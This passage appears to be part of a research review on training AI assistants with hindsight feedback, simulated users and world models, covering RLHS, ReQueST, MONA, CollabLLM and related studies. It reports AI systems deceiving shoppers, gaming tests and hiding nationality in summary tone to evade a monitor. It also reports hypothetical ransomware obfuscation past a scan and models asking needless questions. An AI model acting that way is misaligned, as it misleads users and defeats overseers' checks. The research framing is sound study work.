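Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use assistants based on Llama-3-8B, each trained with DPO on one of the two types of label. Each person got one of ten shopping scenarios and a requirement. They could ask about the feature or the price, and then had to buy something or leave. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers also said whether they would keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

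| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before seeing the result, which is the best evidence for the theory's premise. The assistants differed greatly in usefulness, but people couldn't tell from the conversation. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no significant correlation with utility. That assistant gave false information in 80% of the scenarios, while the other never did.

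The study had 200 participants, but the assistants' answers were written in advance, so it compares the models' behavior in only ten scenarios, each seen by ten people per model. Participants made real decisions, but they were told what to want, spent no money of their own and never took a television home, so the study did not measure real consequences. The outcome they saw followed the same rule that defined success in training. The results therefore show that the honesty learned with simulated customers helps real ones, but not that the simulator predicts what happens after a real purchase.

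### What the simulated result can't fix

Simulated results may help partly because they include facts from the specification sheet that the evaluator otherwise lacks. To separate this effect from that of the simulation itself, a developer could add a third condition in which the evaluator gets the sheet but no simulated result. If that works equally well, providing the sheet would take less work. Simulation should have a larger advantage when the facts are available but their consequences are hard to work out, as with a loan whose interest rate changes after two years.

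Liang and colleagues correctly argue that the assistant has no incentive to manipulate the simulator's errors, because those errors don't depend on what it writes. But the assistant can still benefit from an error it can't change. Suppose television A is really worth 0.5 to a customer and television B only 0.2, because B often breaks down. The simulator ignores breakdowns and gives B 0.7. If the assistant's reply persuades more customers to buy B, the labels favor that reply, even though each customer who switches from A to B loses 0.3. The shopping experiments allow little of this bias because the outcome depends mainly on whether one feature is present.

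Partial hindsight also leaves the customer with false beliefs about the products they didn't buy. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but can't see the prices. Options A and B both have such racks, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. The assistant trained on partial hindsight says that only A meets the requirement. The customer buys A, confirms that the racks adjust, and has no reason to complain, because the simulated outcome doesn't include the cheaper model. The purchase has a utility of only 770/950, or 0.81. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper model, although a real shopper rarely learns that much.

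Prediction is harder when the outcome is a change in the person. If an assistant tutors a student, a good explanation helps the student understand the subject, and a simulator can't predict this without reading the explanation. The simulator's prompt then has to include the conversation, and the assistant may learn to write explanations that make the simulator predict success. How closely simulated people resemble real ones matters much more here than in the television example, where the important facts are about the television.

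### ReQueST and the choice of what to show

RLHS shows the evaluator whatever outcome a sampled conversation happens to produce. If rare outcomes are the important ones, the evaluator may never see them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, had already proposed asking people to judge behavior that never happened, and searched for the behavior that would be most informative. Their method, called ReQueST, works as follows:

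1. Let a random policy explore, and train a world model on the recordings.
2. Use the world model to construct an imagined course of events $\tau$ that maximizes $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$. Here $J$ measures how useful a label would be, and $p$ is the world model's estimate of how likely the events are.
3. Ask the user to mark each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and train several reward models on the answers.
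4. Repeat until the user is satisfied with the reward models, and only then let an agent act on them.

Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$. The first selects events on which the reward models disagree, and the second selects events unlike any labelled so far. The third selects events with a very low predicted reward, which supply examples of danger. The fourth selects events with a very high predicted reward. If the user marks one of these as bad, the developer has found a flaw in the reward model that an agent would have exploited.

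In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a map without entering a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training, but near the trap during testing. ReQueST learned to recognize all the unsafe positions without sending an agent into them to collect labels. The baselines collected labels only on behavior carried out in the training environment, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that ordinary exploration would miss the trap, so the size of the difference is little evidence of how the methods would compare on other tasks.

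The weight $\lambda$ controls how realistic the imagined events are. On the map, the method needed to be able to place the agent in positions it couldn't have reached from its starting point. In a car-racing game, the best results came from events that followed the world model exactly. Reddy and colleagues note that unrealistic scenes can be hard to judge, but the users in all these experiments were programs that applied the true reward and could label strange scenes without difficulty. The experiments therefore didn't test whether people can label such scenes reliably.

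Searching for a high predicted reward could also be useful with RLHS. A developer could look for conversations that the trained reward model scores highly, simulate several outcomes for each with a different simulator, and show people those outcomes. In the example of the unreliable television, this might find many conversations that recommend B, and a reviewer who knows about the breakdowns could then correct the simulator.

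### The case for judging in advance

Hindsight feedback rewards whatever leads to a good-looking outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that this is dangerous when an agent takes many steps and can find plans that nobody understands. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, pays the agent only for steps that an overseer considers useful in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA pick actions by different sums:

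$$\text{ordinary: } \max_a\; r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{later rewards}\big], \qquad \text{MONA: } \max_a\; r(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The approval $r^A(s,a)$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action led to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer. The agent gains nothing from a step whose purpose is to make a later reward easier to cheat.

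In one experiment, a language model first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program that has to pass them. A second model rewards tests that are valid and correct but doesn't check whether they cover the problem. When the task was to sort a list, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent, trained with the same rewards for tests and programs, wrote a program that sorted the list. Across the problems, MONA scored lower on the reward used in training and higher on separate tests that the agent never saw.

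Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, because neither step would have earned the full reward without the other. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the same task, an agent could write a program that lists the expected test answers. It also doesn't help with sycophancy, in which a single reply earns approval by telling people what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their agent still has an incentive to make the overseer believe an action will turn out well, which is the problem RLHS is meant to solve.

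### When approval comes from simulated runs

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is directly relevant to consequence-based labels. A language model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan based only on the summary. A monitor penalizes any reference to nationality. Correct decisions are defined by invented records in which nationality predicts the answer every time and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

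The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favorably, but for an English applicant with the same figures, it wrote that the margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality, this agent's score dropped sharply while MONA's hardly changed, which confirmed that the ordinary agent's decisions depended on nationality.

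They then replaced the overseer's approval of each summary with a simulated run. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the score of that decision became the approval. This is a consequence-based label, with the summary as the candidate action and the frozen model as the continuation policy. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the rewarded decision, and nationality again affected the result. Freezing the continuation policy stops an agent from coordinating with its own later steps, but the agent can still learn how the frozen model reacts.

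The outcome measure gave full marks for biased decisions. Penalizing any dependence on nationality would have removed the incentive, but a developer can only add that penalty after thinking of the problem, and Farquhar and colleagues are concerned with problems that no one has thought of. Even an overseer who doesn't suspect a trick has no reason to approve a gloomier tone when asked in advance whether it makes for a better summary.

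Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval from safest to least safe. The ranking rests on reasoning rather than on a systematic test.

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Rejects good plans the overseer can't follow |
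| The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a trick to pay off and not mention it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | The same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |

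RLHS most resembles the case in which the overseer finishes the task in a simulator, except that a simulated customer replaces the overseer. Labels from runs that the agent's own policy completes rank one place lower. Farquhar and colleagues note that using a simulator has one advantage even in that case, which is that the agent can't learn tricks that depend on features of the world the simulator lacks.

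The two approaches can rank actions by the same quantity. If the approval equals the expected value of the next state under an expert's policy $\pi$, MONA chooses the action with the highest $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. A consequence-based label with the expert as its continuation policy also ranks actions by $Q^{\pi}$. But the approaches estimate this value differently, so an action that works for reasons no one can explain gets full credit from simulated runs and none from an overseer's prediction.

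Such an action may be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be excellent. MONA would probably never have learned it. In Go, missing such a move would be purely a loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the outcome measure is incomplete, a success that nobody can explain may just as well come from exploiting gaps in the measure.

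### How good the approval has to be

An overseer's predictions will often be wrong, so it matters how much error MONA can tolerate. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for extra points. They computed perfect approval from a policy that behaves as intended, then added random noise. With more noise, the agent performed the task less reliably. Letting it look several steps ahead helped compensate, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back. Even with a lot of noise, there was an intermediate number of steps at which the agent performed well without cheating.

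Random noise is an easy test, because real overseers make systematic mistakes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the same grid world but replaced the perfect approval with predictions from trained classifiers. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, ordinary reinforcement learning cheats in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval never cheats and behaves as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best run with learned approval didn't cheat either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

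Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn to cheat, so this result doesn't establish that learned approval is safe but useless. It mainly shows that researchers need to report the success rate alongside a low cheating rate.

### Which kind of feedback to use

Hindsight feedback is the better choice when the main problem is that the evaluator predicts outcomes poorly. It suits the television example because the assistant has facts that the customer lacks, a single decision follows, and the result is easy to judge once it is known. Approval in advance would work badly there if the overseer had to rely on the assistant's description of the product.

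Approving actions in advance makes more sense when the outcome measure is unreliable and the agent takes many steps. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make a profit and discovers it can send ransomware by email. A simulated run that ends with money in the account looks like a success. If the reward includes a scan for malicious code, the agent may also learn to compress the code so that the scan misses it. An overseer who judges each step would see no reason to reward the compression, even if they hadn't thought of ransomware.

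MONA reduces the reward an agent can earn, and Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually detect and correct those systems' cheating. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. In reply to RLHS, they argue that for future systems with superhuman abilities it will be safer to keep foresight feedback and address sycophancy in other ways, such as giving the overseer better tools. One simple tool is a specification sheet from a source other than the agent.

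Many tasks fall between these cases. For example, an agent might handle customer complaints over several weeks, with success defined as no further complaint within 30 days. Simulated outcomes can show that a friendly promise of a refund backfires when the refund never arrives, but they would also reward an agent for making the complaint form hard to find.

In such a task, a developer can ask the evaluator to predict whether an action will help, then show the simulated outcome and ask for a second judgement. If the evaluator approved an action that turned out badly in most runs, the hindsight judgement is probably the better label. If the evaluator saw no point in an action that turned out well, the action could be another move 37 or a way of cheating, so someone should inspect it before it enters the training data. This method keeps most of the benefit of RLHS in the television example, where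 the error is too much optimism, and catches the hidden complaint form. It requires a second judgement for each action and causes some delay in learning unusual strategies.

Other recent work trains on the gap between forecasts and outcomes. In *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), an agent predicts whether its own action will eventually succeed, using only the information it has at that moment, and may answer that it is uncertain. Training then weights each run by whether the outcome was a surprise. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) uses hindsight without an explicit forecast. A teacher model sees what an action led to and reassesses each token of the action, and a student model that hasn't seen the result learns to match the teacher's probabilities. In both methods the feedback comes from the action the agent took, so neither needs a simulator to produce the outcome. But a surprising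 success calls for the same caution here, since a forecast can be wrong because the agent found a better plan or because the measure of success is flawed.

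## Labelling conversation turns with simulated users

RLHS compares whole conversations, so its labels don't show which reply made one conversation better than another. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) labels single replies. At each turn the assistant proposes several replies, a user simulator continues the conversation from each one, and the reply that leads to the better conversations becomes the preferred one. This matters most for clarifying questions. A question gives the user nothing by itself, so an evaluator who sees only the next message tends to prefer a complete answer, even one based on a wrong guess about what the user wanted.

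### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Each simulated user has a goal $g$ that the assistant can't see, such as a particular article or a program that passes certain tests. Write $t$ for the conversation up to and including a candidate reply, and $f$ for a simulated continuation of at most $w$ turns, where a turn is one user message and one assistant reply. The candidate's score is

$$\text{MR}(t \mid g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid t)}\big[R^*(t \cup f \mid g)\big]$$

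This "multiturn-aware reward" is an action value in which the whole reward arrives at the end of the run. Wu and colleagues estimate it from three runs per candidate with $w = 2$, and score each conversation $c$ with

$$R^*(c \mid g) \approx S\big(\text{Extract}(c),\, y_g\big) \;-\; \min\big[\lambda \cdot \text{TokenCount}(c),\, 1\big] \;+\; R_{\text{LLM}}(c)$$

- **Task success.** The first term takes the final solution out of the conversation and compares it with a reference $y_g$. The comparison is the pass rate on tests for code, correctness for math, and overlap with the goal article for documents.
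- **Length.** In coding and math $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens cost 0.5 and the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. Documents are longer, so there $\lambda$ is 0.0001.
- **Interactivity.** A language model judges how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1.

GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It receives the goal and a page of instructions to be vague early on, make occasional mistakes, mention personal preferences and end the chat once the goal is met.

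GPT-4o played the assistant in the conversations used as training data. The better-scoring reply became "chosen" and a worse one "rejected", and the first simulated turn after the chosen reply extended the conversation to the next decision point. This gave 500 conversations per task, with around 2,500 turns. Wu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the chosen replies and, with DPO, on the pairs. In further online training, the model being trained replaced GPT-4o as the assistant in the simulation. The stored labels measure how much a question helps when GPT-4o uses the answer, but a smaller model that ignores half of the answer gains less from asking.

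With only three runs per reply, the labels are noisy. If two replies succeed 60% and 50% of the time and ties are broken at random, only about 59% of labels favor the better reply.

### A question that wins after two turns

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a Python function that tokenizes a text file (splits it into words) using the NLTK language toolkit. In reply A, the assistant writes a complete function that also converts the text to lowercase and removes punctuation and common words, though the user requested none of this. In reply B, the assistant asks which tokenizer to use, how to handle errors and whether NLTK is already installed.

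A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers A because it looks more complete. Both replies score 0 on immediate task success, since A's program is wrong and B contains no program. Adding length and interactivity to the score puts B slightly ahead. B is far ahead once the simulator adds two or three more turns, because the simulated user answers B's questions and the next program passes every test. After A, the user objects to the extra steps and the final program still fails.

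Suppose the conversation after A runs to 1,500 tokens, fails the tests and gets 0.3 for interactivity, for a total of 0 − 0.75 + 0.3 = −0.45. The conversation after B runs to 1,100 tokens, passes and gets 0.8, for a total of 1 − 0.55 + 0.8 = 1.25. If A's program had passed too, B would still score 0.7 higher, and 0.5 of that would come from the interactivity judge.

### Results on three tasks

The table compares the original model, the same model with a prompt that tells it to ask questions, and the version trained with online DPO. GPT-4o-mini plays the user throughout.

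| | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with goal (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Math: accuracy | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity: documents / code / math | 46 / 22 / 44 | 62 / 34 / 46 | 92 / 52 / 60 |
| Thousands of tokens: documents / code / math | 2.49 / 1.59 / 3.40 | 2.18 / 1.51 / 2.90 | 2.00 / 1.31 / 2.37 |

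Wu and colleagues report an 18.5% improvement in task performance, which is the average of three relative gains over the stronger baseline. In absolute terms, the trained model solves four more math problems and two more coding problems per hundred. PPO did somewhat better than online DPO on documents and code. The largest gains are in interactivity, where the judge is instructed to give the top mark only to an assistant that asks all the relevant questions. Training rewarded nearly the same thing, so these gains are unsurprising.

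They compared windows of one, two and three turns on the document task. Longer windows generally gave better documents and shorter conversations, but they chose two turns as the best balance of gains and cost. Scoring only the immediate reply ($w = 0$) on the same three reward terms did worse than all three windows. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the simulated turns help, because the reward is otherwise the same.

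### Two hundred writers

Wu and colleagues also paid 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with the original model, the prompted one or the trained one. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original. They also spent 15.6% less time than those who used the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. About 57% of people using the trained model rated their finished document 9 or 10, compared with 39% using the original. Everyone had to take at least eight turns, so the study could hardly show whether the trained model finishes a task in fewer turns.

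Users can be more satisfied and take less time even as they accept more faulty results. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, with an assistant that either answered at once or asked two clarifying questions first. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a requirement stated in the task. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a fault when a question had covered that part of the decision. Some of the time saved in Wu and colleagues' study may therefore have come from less checking. The document ratings don't rule this out, because the same people gave them.

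### Needless questions

Wu and colleagues used Abg-CoQA, a set of clear and ambiguous questions about texts, to test the model trained on coding. The model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and answer it otherwise.

| | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| Trained model | 52.8% | 72.3% |

When a user's question is clear, the trained model asks a needless question 28% of the time, up from 10% for the original model. Wu and colleagues average each model's accuracy on ambiguous and clear questions, which gives 62.6% for the trained model and 53.3% for the original. This average treats the two kinds of question as equally common. If fewer than a third of users' questions are ambiguous, the trained model picks the wrong action more often than the original did.

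The reward makes this likely. A short question and its answer add perhaps 60 tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.03 in the coding task, while the interactivity judge can add up to 1. The length term also leaves out most of the burden of a needless question on a real person, who has to stop, read and reply.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, had already used simulated turns to label preferences, with a stricter rule. They take a factual question whose accepted answer depends on how it is read, and create one simulated user for each answer. A clarifying question's score is the share of these users who get their own answer after one more exchange. A direct answer's score is the share it already satisfies, and ties go to the direct answer.

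Suppose a user's question about football could refer to either of two sports. A direct answer satisfies half of users and scores 0.5, while a good clarifying question scores 1. If the user's question has only one reading, both replies score 1 and the direct answer wins the tie. Compared with labelling based on the first reply alone, this method improved the match with users' expected answers by 4 to 5 points across three models and made decisions about when to ask 3% more accurate. The tie rule works because the outcome is a short answer that a program can check. With a noisy reward like Wu and colleagues', exact ties are rare, so a developer would need to require a minimum margin before a clarifying question can win.

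### The causal claim

Wu and colleagues argue in an appendix that their reward estimates the causal effect of a reply by "front-door adjustment". This formula removes the influence of a confounder when the entire effect of an action $x$ on an outcome $y$ passes through a measured intermediate step $m$:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')\,P(x')$$

The textbook example is smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer. The appendix's equation has no intermediate step and no sum over alternative actions. It takes the expected reward given the conversation before the reply, $t^h$:

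$$\mathbb{E}_{t_{1:K} \sim P(t_{1:K} \mid t^h)}\big[R^*(t_{1:K} \mid g)\big]$$

The candidate reply doesn't appear in the condition, so every candidate gets the same number. That number is the state value, an average over the replies the assistant might give.

The definition in the main text includes the reply and needs no adjustment, because setting the reply and running the simulator is an intervention. The scores therefore estimate a causal effect, though only on simulated users. The written goal stays the same in both branches, but Lin and colleagues found that unstated traits such as patience can still change with the reply.

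The appendix also calls methods that learn from the final scores of whole conversations "fundamentally correlational". That is too harsh when the assistant generated those conversations itself, because no hidden factor then influenced its replies. In that case, the advantage of branching is that it needs far fewer conversations.

### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with 451 people. The participants played the same 165 airline and retail customers as 31 simulators did, and talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2.

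The simulated customers were too easy for the agent. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8%. These models put more details into each message and rarely complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people.

Zhou and colleagues combine the differences into an index from 0 to 100, which averages four scores for behavior, one for how closely the agent's success rates match, and one for the ratings given afterwards. Groups of people score 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and more capable models weren't reliably better. A prompt that described the known differences made some behaviors more humanlike, but lowered GPT-5-mini's index from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

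Simulated users also judge too generously. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent were higher than people's by 55% of the length of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality. Automatic checks of the final database often disagreed with people too. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Known faults in τ-bench's tasks may explain some of this disagreement. The participants were also playing a role, so customers with a real cancelled flight may judge the conversations differently.

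Simulator errors distort preference labels when they favor one kind of reply. An error that raises every score equally cancels out when two replies are compared. Suppose a direct answer works 90% of the time if the user has stated every requirement and 30% of the time if one is missing. Asking a clarifying question first leads to success 90% of the time in both cases, but 0.1 is subtracted for the user's effort in answering, so asking scores 0.8. If 10% of real users leave something out, the direct answer scores 0.84 on average and is the better reply. If the simulator leaves something out half the time, the direct answer scores only 0.6, and the labels favor asking.

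Wu and colleagues prompt the simulated user to be vague and reveal details later. This may be a reasonable correction for simulators that volunteer everything, but the prompt then partly determines how much a clarifying question is worth. Records of real conversations are a better source for estimating that value.

### How the simulator changes the assistant

A simulator could be unrealistic and still train a good assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training the same 3-billion-parameter assistant against different simulators and keeping everything else constant. The assistant had conversations of up to five turns, two judge models scored each one, and GRPO made the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely. All the simulators in the main comparison came from the same 14-billion-parameter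 model:

- The basic role-player gets a goal and a prompt adapted from Wu and colleagues' work.
- The second version starts from a real user's opening message and then plays the role.
- The third also gets a random personality, such as an impatient user.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned to write users' messages from about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. It also starts from a real opening message.

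They then tested each assistant on WildBench, 1,024 difficult conversations with real users, each with a checklist for judging the reply.

| Assistant trained with | Checklist items satisfied | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player, real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player, real opening and personality | 57.7% | 61.3% |
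| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

In one study, 283 people each wrote a text with two assistants side by side and picked the better reply at every turn. The assistant trained with the basic role-player did not detectably improve on the untrained one, winning 50.6% of the time. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of the time against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player.

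The human study included only the basic role-player, which invents its opening messages. Some of the difference people noticed may therefore come from training on real openings. On WildBench, the real opening message accounts for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench also somewhat favors the fine-tuned simulator because the benchmark's conversations and the simulator's training data come from the same collection, although Suh and colleagues kept the two sets separate.

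The assistants' training scores didn't show the problem. The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 88.5 out of 100 when talking to it, almost the same as the 88.7 of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. When they talked to a new simulator fine-tuned on later conversations, they scored 73.0 and 82.8 respectively. Using a larger model made the fine-tuned simulator better for training but didn't significantly improve role-players. Fine-tuning helped most in creative writing, role-play and editing, and made no significant difference in math and coding, where the result depends less on the user.

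These results don't refute Wu and colleagues, who got gains with real people from a role-playing simulator but used a different setup. They trained a larger assistant, branched the conversation at each reply and gave their simulator a complete goal document instead of a one-line intention. Fine-tuned simulators also aren't better at every task. UserLM-8B, which inspired Suh and colleagues' simulator, scored 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below GPT-4o-mini's 72.1. A simulated τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, and models fine-tuned on open-ended chat are bad at that. A developer should choose a simulator for the task and judge it by how well the assistant trained with it performs.

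### Predicting a distribution of reactions

People can react to the same message in different ways, so predicting only the most likely reaction can reverse which of two messages is preferred. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller choosing between asking $90 and $80. The most likely response to either price is acceptance, so predicting only that response favors $90. But buyers accept $90 with a probability of 0.6 and $80 with a probability of 0.9, so the expected revenue is $54 from asking $90 and $72 from asking $80.

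Their world model learns to predict the whole range of reactions:

1. Save the complete state of a simulated interaction, including everyone's private goals.
2. Take one candidate action, sample the other parties' response, restore the state and repeat, for 50 samples per candidate. In some batches every run continues to the end of the interaction.
3. Group the responses, first by what they do (accept, refuse, make a counteroffer) and then by similarity of wording.
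4. For each large group, record its share of the samples, one typical response and the average outcomes. Put the rest in a group called "other".
5. Train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict this table from what the acting agent can see.

The value of an action is then the average over the groups, $\hat{v}(a) = \sum_k p_k\,\mu_k$, where $p_k$ is a group's probability and $\mu_k$ its average outcome. Two replies can have the same average satisfaction even if one leaves everybody mildly content while the other delights most people and drives one in ten away. The table shows this difference, so a developer who cares about the users driven away can take them into account when choosing a label.

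Pham and colleagues use the predictions to choose actions at run time. An agent proposes up to four actions, sees the predicted reactions, then picks an action. They tested this in negotiation, role-play, scripted social scenes, mediation and a task with private information. The world model was not trained on the last two. Their method had the best average on 13 of 15 measures, some of which overlap.

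| What the agent sees in the negotiation task | Average customer benefit |
|---|---|
| Candidate actions without predictions | 195 |
| One predicted response per action | 206 |
| Expected outcomes only, from a model trained to predict averages | 209 |
| 30 separately generated responses per action | 256 |
| The predicted distribution | 273 |

Keeping only the most likely group from the predicted distribution lowered the benefit from 273 to 244, and giving all groups equal probability lowered it to 255, so including the less likely groups and using the predicted probabilities both helped. In a role-play environment, predicting the distribution used about a sixteenth as many tokens as 30 separate responses.

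These experiments used language models in place of people, and Pham and colleagues didn't test whether a reaction predicted at 20% occurs 20% of the time. Fifty samples are also too few to capture rare reactions reliably. If a customer has a 1% chance of closing their account, that reaction will be missing from all 50 samples about 60% of the time, and the label won't account for it.

The same procedure could produce preference labels by comparing $\hat{v}$ for two replies. The world model can average over the other parties' private goals because it is trained on many states without those goals as input. A developer who makes labels directly from the 50 samples has to draw new private goals for each run, since a restored state always contains the same ones.

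### Choosing the window, the users and the human test

**Window length.** A single question needs at least one further turn, in which the user answers and the assistant acts on the answer. Wu and colleagues' results support using two further turns. With four candidates and three runs each, two turns take up to 24 simulated user messages and 24 assistant replies per decision point, and a third turn adds up to 12 of each. Longer runs also give the simulator more chances to drift from how people behave. Suh and colleagues suggest starting short runs from many points in real conversations, so that most of the text the simulator reads comes from people. They warn that a window of only one or two turns may hide the benefit of strategies that take longer to work. For example, a tutor's plan for a whole lesson needs either a longer window or an estimate of the student's progress when the run stops.

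**Number and variety of users.** For a fixed number of runs, more users are better than more runs per user. Suppose half of all users succeed 90% of the time after a certain reply and the other half succeed 10% of the time. Twelve runs estimate the average success rate with a standard error of 0.14 if each run has a different user, but 0.25 if the runs are split evenly among three users. Each simulated user should respond to every candidate, so that no reply scores higher because it was tested on easier users.

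The simulated users should also vary as real users do. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares agents trained against one simulator at two temperatures, which set how random its wording is. The agent trained at the low temperature earned higher rewards in training but did worse on a separate test. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, real opening messages and a mix of personalities helped. Some simulated users should ignore a question or give up, in proportions taken from real records, because a set in which half the users are impatient will favor short replies too strongly.

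Developers with enough conversation records can train the simulator itself. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) does this because ready-made simulators tend to agree with the assistant's mistakes. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulator for messages that a judge model can't distinguish from the real user's, though a simulator may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) adds a rating of the assistant after each turn, written from the user's point of view. These ratings could be used as the outcome for a label, but developers need to compare them separately with people's ratings.

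Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, covering every domain and both easy and hard cases. The people whose conversations improved the simulator shouldn't also test it.

The most direct test of preference labels is to take pairs the simulator has labelled, randomly send a real user one of the two replies, and let the conversation continue. Few pairs will reach enough users to be judged individually, but the pooled results show whether the preferred replies lead to better outcomes on average. If preferred replies succeed 60% of the time and rejected ones 50%, the test needs about 385 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The developer should report results for clarifying questions separately, because the average can look good even if the assistant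 asks too many. The outcome should include whether people notice mistakes, because in Zheng and colleagues' experiment satisfaction rose while checking declined.

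## Labelling an agent's actions with a learned world model

An agent that works through a long task often learns only at the end whether it succeeded. A developer could train a world model on the agent's past steps and play out every alternative action to the end. But a task of 40 steps takes up to 40 predictions per simulated run, and any of them can be wrong. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, predict just one step instead. Their method, WM-PPO, does the following at each decision point:

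1. The policy samples four responses, each naming an action, and carries out the first.
2. A world model predicts the next observation for each distinct action.
3. A critic estimates the chance of eventual success from each predicted situation.
4. The action with the highest estimate becomes the preferred one, and training makes it more likely relative to the other samples.

All three models start from the same 4-billion-parameter language model and learn from the agent's own episodes. After training, the policy acts alone.

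The main tests use two text games. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, and the game lists the permitted actions at every step. In ScienceWorld, the agent does elementary science tasks, such as mixing orange paint, and writes its own commands. It declares its answer with the command "focus on", and focusing on a wrong object can end the task in failure. In both games, the reward is 1 if the agent completes the task within 40 actions and 0 otherwise.

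### How a critic replaces the rest of a simulated run

With this reward, the value of a situation is the probability that the current policy succeeds from there. The action value is the average of that probability over the situations $s'$ that the action can lead to:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(s') \mid s,\ a\right]$$

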